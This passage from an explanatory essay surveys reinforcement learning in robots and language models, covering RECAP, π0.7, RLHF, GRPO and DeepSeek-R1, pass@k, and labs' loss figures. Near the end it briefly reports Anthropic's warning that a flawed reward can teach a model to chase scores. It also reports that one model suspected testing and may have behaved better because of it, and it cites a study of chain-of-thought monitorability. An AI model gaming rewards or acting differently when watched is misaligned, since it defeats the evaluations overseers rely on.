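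In a follow-up on Pong and Kangaroo, the agents kept learning after the switch. Their play got worse at first and then improved. Javed and colleagues ran this test only two or three times per game, and some of the improvement may have come from extra practice rather than adapting to the new robot. Still, a robot that keeps learning can correct for small differences that nobody has measured, which a frozen policy cannot do.

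This distribution shift was tiny compared with the gap between a simulator and a real robot, so Javed and colleagues argue for learning on the device. But these policies had trained on only one Robotroller, so their training hadn't prepared them for another. Training on several Robotrollers, or in varied simulations like those used for OpenAI's cube hand, might have made them more robust. The experiment shows that a policy can fit one robot too closely, but it doesn't show that continued learning is the best remedy. Javed and colleagues suggest using the platform to compare learning on the robot with learning in simulation and from human recordings, which would help to settle the question.

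### Learning to walk, and learning something new

Other robots had already learned without a simulator. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, both indoors and on grass, mulch and a hiking trail. Another team had trained the same model of robot with the equivalent of four and a half months of simulated practice, though the resulting policy could handle many kinds of ground. Smith and colleagues got their result without a new algorithm, by making many updates for each step the robot took, keeping those updates stable, and limiting how far each joint could move from a suitable starting pose.

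In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) started the same kind of robot on its back. It learned a model of what its movements did and practised mostly inside that model. After an hour it could roll over, stand up and walk. The researchers then began knocking it over with a pole, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. Like the switch between Robotrollers, this shows a robot adapting to a change by continuing to learn, although the published graph covers a single run.

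| Robot | What it learned | Practice | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Smith and colleagues) | Walking on several kinds of ground | About 20 minutes | Mainly forward speed, estimated by its own sensors |
| Four-legged robot (Wu and colleagues) | Rolling over, standing and walking | About 1 hour | A formula for posture and speed |
| Robotroller | One Atari game per run | 5.5 hours | Tags on the screen |

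Robots were therefore already learning before 2026, and the walking robots learned faster than Physical Atari. Physical Atari adds a choice of quite different tasks and can run for weeks without help, whereas Wu and colleagues had to move their robot whenever it reached the edge of its practice area.

In the 2025 talk, Carmack suggested that people who think robots with general intelligence will arrive soon should test that belief by asking a dancing humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. Engineers can train a robot to dance in advance, but they can't prepare it for a game they haven't thought of. The Robotroller passes only part of this test. It learns a game from scratch, but its builders attached it to the joystick, set the motor positions for all 18 actions by hand and put the reward on the screen.

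## π*0.6, a robot that copies people first and then improves by practice

A robot that moves its arms at random will almost never fold a shirt, so it would learn nothing from a reward for folded shirts. The robotics company Physical Intelligence avoids this problem by first training its robots to copy people and then training them with reward. _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP.

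### From pictures and words to movements

The robot's policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Engineers start with a network already trained on images and text, much of it from the web, then train it to output movements using recordings of robots at work. In most of these recordings, a person controlled the robot's arms remotely. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that the aim is for knowledge from the web to carry over to physical control.

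Physical Intelligence's model takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a command such as "make me an espresso". It first writes the next subtask, such as picking up the cup, then outputs a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second. It learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.

Copying alone leaves a robot unreliable. If the gripper lands slightly off target, the shirt may end up in a position that no demonstration contains, and the next mistake is likely to be bigger. Physical Intelligence's announcement, _π*0.6_ (2025), says that it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time from demonstrations, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Copying also gives the robot no way to become faster than the people it copies.

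### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

RECAP adds practice in these steps:

1. Engineers pretrain a policy and a separate value function on demonstrations of many tasks. They then train the policy further on demonstrations of one target task.
2. The robot attempts that task hundreds of times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong.
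3. The engineers train the value function on all the data for the task. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. For an attempt that succeeds, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left.
4. A program uses the value function to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better than expected things went over the next 50 steps, or one second.
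5. The program labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" if not. The engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive. Human corrections always do.
6. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is put to work, it always gets the label "positive".
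7. The engineers can repeat steps 2 to 6. Each round starts again from the pretrained networks, which keeps the policy from drifting.

The formula for the advantage is

A = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀ + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function expects a robot to need another 1,000 steps to fold a shirt, so V(before) is −1,000. The next 50 steps bring a total reward of −50, and the advantage depends on how much work is left after them. (The real system rescales its values to lie between −1 and 0.)

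| What happens in that second | Steps still expected | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The fold goes faster than expected | 900 | −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50 |
| The fold goes as expected | 950 | −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0 |
| An arm crumples the shirt | 1,300 | −50 − 1,300 + 1,000 = −350 |

RECAP uses a value function to assign credit to individual actions. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle may not fail until it tries to insert the holder. If the value function has learned that such grasps lead to failure, its estimate drops at the grasp, and RECAP labels the grasp negative.

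The value function learns from how each attempt ended rather than by the TD rule, although the advantage resembles a TD error stretched over 50 steps. Amin and colleagues concede that TD learning might train a better value function, but they found theirs simple and very reliable. The policy still learns by copying recorded actions rather than in the usual RL way, and reward only determines how those actions are labeled.

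### Shirts, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a robot with two arms. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which rises when the robot gets either faster or more reliable. The last column compares each policy with the one that had learned from demonstrations of the task but had not yet practised:

| Task | Success means | Practice attempts | Effect of practice |
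|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput rose by 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds without a critical mistake | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
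| Factory boxes | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |

The final policies also beat two baselines that had no extra training on the task, one pretrained by plain copying and one pretrained with advantage labels. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

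In its announcement, the company makes a stronger claim about espresso than the paper does, saying that practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput. With a final success rate above 90%, that would mean failures fell more than fivefold. The paper's figure for the drop in failures, "about a factor of two", is safer.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the policy often got it wrong before practice. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning from reward without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment. The test shows that RECAP can remove a particular mistake, but it's unclear whether reward alone was responsible.

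The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. The researchers tried two established methods on the same T-shirt data, including PPO, a widely used RL algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Both struggled to improve on the policy that had only copied demonstrations.

### What reward added

The T-shirt task is the clearest test of practice because nobody corrected the robot during it. If every attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds, 600 attempts would have taken about 33 hours. That is very little compared with the demonstrations used in pretraining or the 13,000 simulated years used to train OpenAI's cube hand, yet the practice made the robot 50% more productive. Most of the gain was in speed, because the success rate was already close to its maximum.

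It would be misleading to turn this into a percentage of the robot's competence, because the two contributions don't simply add up. Without demonstrations there would have been almost no successes to reward. RECAP also explores very little: it relies on random variation in the policy and on people stepping in. So the results show that reward can make a copied skill faster and more dependable, but not that it could have discovered how to make an espresso. (The same problem of dividing the credit comes up with language models.)

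On espresso and varied laundry, the gains from practice include the effect of human corrections. In a revised version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained a T-shirt policy without the robot's own attempts, and it did worse than the full method. They found that whether corrections or unaided practice helped more depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best. The paper lacks a comparison in which people spend the same number of hours recording more demonstrations. Without it, we can't tell whether practice was a better use of the robot's time or whether any additional data would have helped.

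The reward also came from people. Annotators judged each attempt on several criteria, such as how neat the fold was or how stable the stack of boxes was, and the researchers combined these judgments into a single verdict. People also had to reset the task after each attempt. Human grading solves the problem of writing a reward for a messy household job, but a robot that needs it is still far from learning unattended.

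### One policy for each task

The pretrained model can do many tasks, but practice turns it into a separate specialist for each one. Practice at making espresso therefore could not have affected how well the robot did laundry, so the experiments don't show whether practice on one task helps with another.

*Z-1*, a study by the Zioneer Robot Team (2026), gives some reason to expect problems when a model practises several tasks together. The team applied RL to an earlier Physical Intelligence model in a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks and raised the average success rate from 67.4% to 80.6%, but trained on each task separately so that learning one would not interfere with another.

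RECAP's specialists also learn only between rounds, while the Atari-playing Robotroller adjusts its network during play. One round of training takes about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, though this varies from 20 to 520 hours.

Physical Intelligence has since developed a method for learning during practice. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues rely on the large VLA model for general competence and train a small actor and critic that take a compact summary of its internal state as input. The actor refines the large model's movements. The method is meant for jobs such as fastening a zip tie or plugging in a network cable. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) notes that picking up a screwdriver may be easy, but lining it up with a tiny screw is much harder. According to a summary of the study, *[Paper Notes] RL Token* (2026), the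 robot improved on four precise tasks within minutes to a few hours of practice, and became up to three times faster in the hardest phase. Here too, RL improved a skill that the robot largely had already.

### Copying the specialists

In April 2026 the company put the specialists' skills back into one model. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a new VLA model on human demonstrations, videos of people, failed attempts and recordings of the RECAP robots practising. The model also received labels for each attempt's speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot had made mistakes. To get the best performance, the researchers ask the model for high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

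This single model matched the specialists at espresso, laundry and boxes without any further training on those tasks, and had a higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. It did worse on all the tasks when the researchers left out either the recordings of robots working on their own or the labels. So a general model can pick up the results of practice by copying recordings of it. This fits the weak reading of the argument for RL better than the strong one. In the weak reading, reward is one necessary part among several. The result doesn't show that practising one task improves another, because the model's training data included recordings of practice on the tasks it was tested on.

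The model's ability to handle new situations seems to come mainly from the variety of its data. On short tasks the company had collected no robot data for, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance much more than removing a random fifth. The model also folded shirts on a larger robot that the company had never recorded folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time.

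Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They admit that with so much data, it is hard to be sure what is truly unfamiliar.

The model needed help with longer new tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just asked to, but it could load one when a person talked it through the steps. One of the researchers told reporters that in an early air-fryer experiment, half an hour spent improving the instructions raised the success rate from 5% to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. Ai and colleagues suggest RL on the new task itself as a next step. That would be a harder test of RL than improving at a chore that people have already shown the robot.

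### Unfamiliar homes and working businesses

Amin and colleagues measured success rates in the settings where the robots had practised. They also ran the robots for long periods elsewhere. One folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These demonstrations are encouraging, but they have no published success rate. Ai and colleagues measured how well their model followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, and it clearly beat the company's earlier models.

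The company ran all these tests itself. Independent tests matter because Kadam and Parsa report that some VLA models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Businesses that use the robots provide some evidence from outside the laboratory, but they are the company's partners and used π0.6, the version without RECAP, so their results don't show what practice for reward would have added. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's worked without human help 92% of the time and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. A packaging firm that works with Physical Intelligence says that reliability and speed improved noticeably with each new model.

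On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets outside researchers train its latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots, which makes the models easier to test.

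## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Like Physical Intelligence's robots, large language models first learn to copy people, through pretraining on trillions of words, and then practise for reward. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in RL terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible token a probability. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete, though a designer can also reward intermediate steps.

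Reinforcement learning could hardly begin with an untrained language model. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A pretrained model writes sentences from the start, and some of them answer the question it is given.

### Learning from human ratings

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, so engineers first got the reward from people. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and the company soon used it for ChatGPT:

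1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to copy them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many requests, and people rank them. A second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits the rankings.
3. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores.

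The reward model treats the gap between two scores as a measure of how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of answers that no person has read.

But it only imitates human judgement, and a language model that trains against it for long enough finds answers that score well and read badly. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

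reward = score − β log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times likelier, the penalty is 0.46.

People preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model almost certainly stored less knowledge, but it had the advantage of following people's instructions.

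### Learning from answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. OpenAI released the first models known for this kind of training in September 2024 but did not publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025 in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

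DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage that compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. The algorithm then makes every token in the two right answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

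The mean takes the place of a value function by estimating how much reward the model could expect on this question, so DeepSeek did not need to train a critic. However, this makes credit assignment crude. If a right answer contains a mistake that the model later noticed and corrected, the tokens of the mistake get +1.7 like all the others. By contrast, RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's robots, could mark down a single bad grasp because it had a value function for every moment.

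If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the question, however long it spent on it. The same happens if all eight are right. How often a group teaches anything depends on the model's existing success rate:

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers |
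|---|---|
| 95% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

This kind of RL depends on what the model can already do after pretraining. Sampling more answers raises the chance of finding a correct one, but at most in proportion to the number sampled. If a model gets a question right once in a billion attempts, it would need to sample about a billion answers to find one worth reinforcing.

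DeepSeek's most striking experiment was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers took the company's pretrained model and went straight to RL, without first showing it worked solutions. It received a reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the study that appeared in Nature in September 2025. When the researchers took the most common of many answers, the figure was 86.7%. The model also began to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered, to check its own work and to abandon approaches that were failing. The reward did not ask for any of these habits. (It also mixed languages and was hard to read, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning before the RL.)

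The pretrained model's 15.6% matters as much as the 77.9%, because solving about one problem in six gave RL some correct answers to reward. A second experiment, with a much smaller model, supports the view that starting ability matters. The small model solved 47% of the AIME problems after RL of its own, but 72.6% when it was instead trained to copy about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1.

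In 2025 Sholto Douglas, who worked on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that RL in language models had "finally worked". But he said that competitive programming and mathematics were basically the only areas with conclusive evidence.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now solves on the first try problems that used to take it several attempts.

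Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, also from 2025. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A made-up test with two problems shows why k matters:

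| Model | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high when given one attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Two versions of a smaller model had 1,024 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems. Both versions solved 19 of them, and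 only the original solved another 4. The RL-trained version solved none that the original had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but less likely to find some rarer ones.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the model's solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, using another language model as the judge. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even at large k. So the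 original model probably caught up at large k partly by guessing, although the language model judge will make mistakes too.

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They kept the model close to a reference version, as in training on human ratings, but periodically replaced the reference with the current model so that the model could keep changing. The trained model often beat the original at large k, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, which the original already handled well, the range of problems the model could solve hardly grew or even shrank after training.

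This is compatible with GRPO, even though a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because a model trained on many tasks can pick up a skill on one where it sometimes succeeds and use it on another where it never did. Training on varied problems would then help a model solve problems it couldn't learn to solve through repeated attempts at those problems alone.

Some gains from RL need hardly any information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues used RL to train a mathematical model from the Qwen family, which many such studies use, and raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points. With random rewards, the score still rose by 21.4 points. The model already tended to reason in computer code, which helped it solve problems, and training strengthened its existing tendencies. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Results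 from several model families are therefore better evidence for claims about RL than results from Qwen alone.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If it can't repair mistakes, it will complete the proof less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. If RL raises its accuracy per step to 99.9%, it will succeed 37% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but no feasible number of attempts would have produced the proof before, so in practice the ability is new. Yue and colleagues are probably right about short problems and modest training runs, but their result is a poor guide to what RL adds on work that takes hours or days.

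### How much one score can teach

A separate objection concerns efficiency. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single score for all of them. If it had a 25% chance of being right, learning whether it was right provides about 0.8 bits of information, by the standard formula

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. If the chance was 1%, the score provides only 0.08 bits on average, since the model nearly always fails and failure is no surprise.

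Pretraining gives the model the right answer at every token. When OpenAI tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on the company's own code, the model failed to predict about 1.4 bits of information per token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens contain around 14,000 bits, or some 18,000 times as much as the score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used similar reasoning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* to argue that moving from pretraining to RL could reduce what a model learns per hour of training by as much as a factor of a million. AlphaZero avoided much of this problem because its search gave it a target for every move.

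*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, provides indirect support for the argument. They froze a language model's weights and trained only a very small set of added ones. For RL on mathematics, this worked as well as training the whole network, as expected if the rewards contained little information to store. Training the model to imitate large sets of examples required more added weights.

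But bits are a poor measure of usefulness. Most of the unpredictable detail in a web page is useless for solving an equation, while the score measures exactly what the engineers want and comes from the model's own mistakes. The calculation explains why RL takes so much compute and why starting from scratch would be hopeless, but it doesn't set a limit on how much a well-chosen bit can change a model that has already learned a great deal.

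### What the laboratories' own figures suggest

Until late 2026, outsiders had little data on how much each stage contributed to the best models. In November and December, OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at OpenAI had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

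Pachocki believes that pretraining creates a model's capabilities and that RL, like prompting, draws them out. OpenAI trained reasoning models because GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) similarly describes an early success in 2023 as unlocking what pretrained models could do.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts more weight on RL, as the stage that "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan's best evidence compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only models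 from the same company are comparable in the middle column:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

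The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

This is strong evidence that something after pretraining matters enormously, but weaker evidence that RL accounts for all of the improvement. o1 and o3 also spend much longer on each question than GPT-4o. RL taught them to use that time well, but some of the gain comes from the time itself. Other parts of training after pretraining changed too. Pachocki accepts the main point, and lists as one weakness of loss as a measure that chains of thought drastically increase a model's capabilities without lowering its loss.

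The share of progress that comes from pretraining seems to have shifted over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's curve as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards. The early part of the curve may be less flat than it looks, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

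The research organisation Epoch AI found a matching acceleration. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Faster pretraining has not had an equally clear effect. According to 机器之心, the evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the index.

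Pretraining and RL also seem to improve different things. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything down first. Lower pretraining loss made the models better at this, while RL could increase their control over what they write in their reasoning. A better pretrained model can therefore do more reasoning before it writes anything, which also gives RL a more capable model to train.

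The disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan resembles the one over Yue's results, and the new figures don't settle Pachocki and Kaplan's. A capability index measures how well a model performs, but can't show whether the pretrained model would have found the same answers in a million attempts. Pretraining and RL are also getting harder to separate because engineers now train on text written by models. If an RL-trained model wrote that text, a later model's pretraining loss may already reflect some of what RL achieved.

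Anthropic uses RL to train its models in thousands of environments, each with its own reward. Kaplan warns that intense training can magnify the effect of one badly designed reward, so that a model learns to chase scores, a danger that pretraining mostly avoids. Kaplan also compares four models that went through the later stages of training together. Their scores on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, down to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as a sign that a stronger pretrained model learns good behaviour more easily, but calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

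### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result is proved in Lean.

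The Riemann proof refutes the argument that a language model trained on human text can never get further than people have, since no earlier text contained such a proof. Proving theorems also suits RL unusually well, because a program like Lean can grade any attempt without human help, and it is very hard to make it accept an invalid proof.

It's much harder to say how much RL contributed. OpenAI's account suggests that better pretraining was important. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Its earlier reasoning models had also been trained with RL, so RL on a weaker pretrained model was evidently not enough. But a new model differs from the last in many ways, and Pachocki doesn't report what the 0.76 model could do without RL. Measuring RL's contribution would require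 testing the model on the same problems before and after RL, with the same computing budget. Small differences in reliability compound over a long proof, so the model without RL might well solve almost none of the problems, even if it had learned every idea the proofs needed.

Mathematics is also the most favourable case for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress seen in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. A model can have thousands of attempted proofs reliably checked in a day, but nobody can quickly find out whether a company's new strategy or a child's upbringing was good.

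### What this does for each reading of the argument

Language models offer almost no support for the strong reading, on which reward is sufficient for intelligence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with far more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, despite the similar name. AlphaGo Zero started with a random network and no human games. R1-Zero was given no worked solutions during RL, but it had already been trained on trillions of tokens, including a great many worked solutions. Its results show that reward can turn knowledge of human writing into skill at solving problems. The researchers did not test whether reward could also supply that knowledge. It probably couldn't have, because when every attempt in a group fails, the reward for correct answers gives the model no signal to learn from.

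A defender of the strong reading might answer that human text records what people learned by pursuing their own rewards, so reward is still the ultimate source. That may be true, but it is a claim about human history. An engineer trying to build a machine learns from it only that someone has to supply the text.

The weak reading, on which RL is one necessary part among several, fits the evidence much better. All the leading laboratories use RL, and the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain unless RL accounts for a large share of it. Still, a part can be useful without being necessary. DeepSeek's small model solved more problems after copying R1 than after its own RL, so a system can have many of the benefits of reward learning without receiving a reward itself. R1 had to learn from reward before anyone could copy it, so this result doesn't contradict the weak reading. But it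 suggests that once enough records of successful practice exist, later systems may need less practice of their own, as Physical Intelligence found when it trained one robot model on recordings of its specialists.

Sutton considers language models a dead end, and his main objection is that they don't learn from their own experience once people are using them. Song and colleagues found a partial exception. They gave GPT-4.1 a puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24, and after each attempt they added the attempt and a numerical reward to its next prompt. Its answers improved over successive attempts, even though its weights stayed fixed. The improvement was smaller when they shortened the record of past attempts or removed the rewards. The model could also supply the rewards itself by judging its own attempts. Its training had apparently given it some ability to use rewards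 as a guide. But whatever it learns this way is stored only in the prompt, so it doesn't carry over to the next user's conversation.

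## Plans for agents that learn from experience alone

Sutton and Silver want to build agents whose learning does carry over. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will come to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used today. Each has since started a company to pursue the idea.

### Human data as a ceiling

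They argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from copying it is slowing. They also argue that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

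Human judgement can hold an agent back too. If an expert grades a proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be key to winning the game.

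Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

The claim about supply has held up poorly, since pretraining began improving quickly again in 2026. The claim about content has held up better, because the language models that proved famous theorems that year had learned from human text but had also practised on problems with checkable answers, the kind of learning Silver and Sutton recommend. So human data probably limits only systems that do nothing but copy it.

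They want future agents to have four features:

| Feature | What it would replace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous stream of experience | Short conversations that leave little behind | A health agent that follows a user's sleep and exercise for months |
| Acting and observing in the world | Exchanging text with a user | A science agent that controls a robot arm in a laboratory |
| Rewards based on consequences | An expert's opinion of a plan | A language tutor rewarded by its pupil's exam results |
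| Planning based on experience | Reasoning copied from people | An agent that predicts how its advice will affect a user's heart rate |

People can still supply the reward by reporting the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it. An expert who judges only the recipe is guessing how the cake will taste.

### The bitter lesson and the big world

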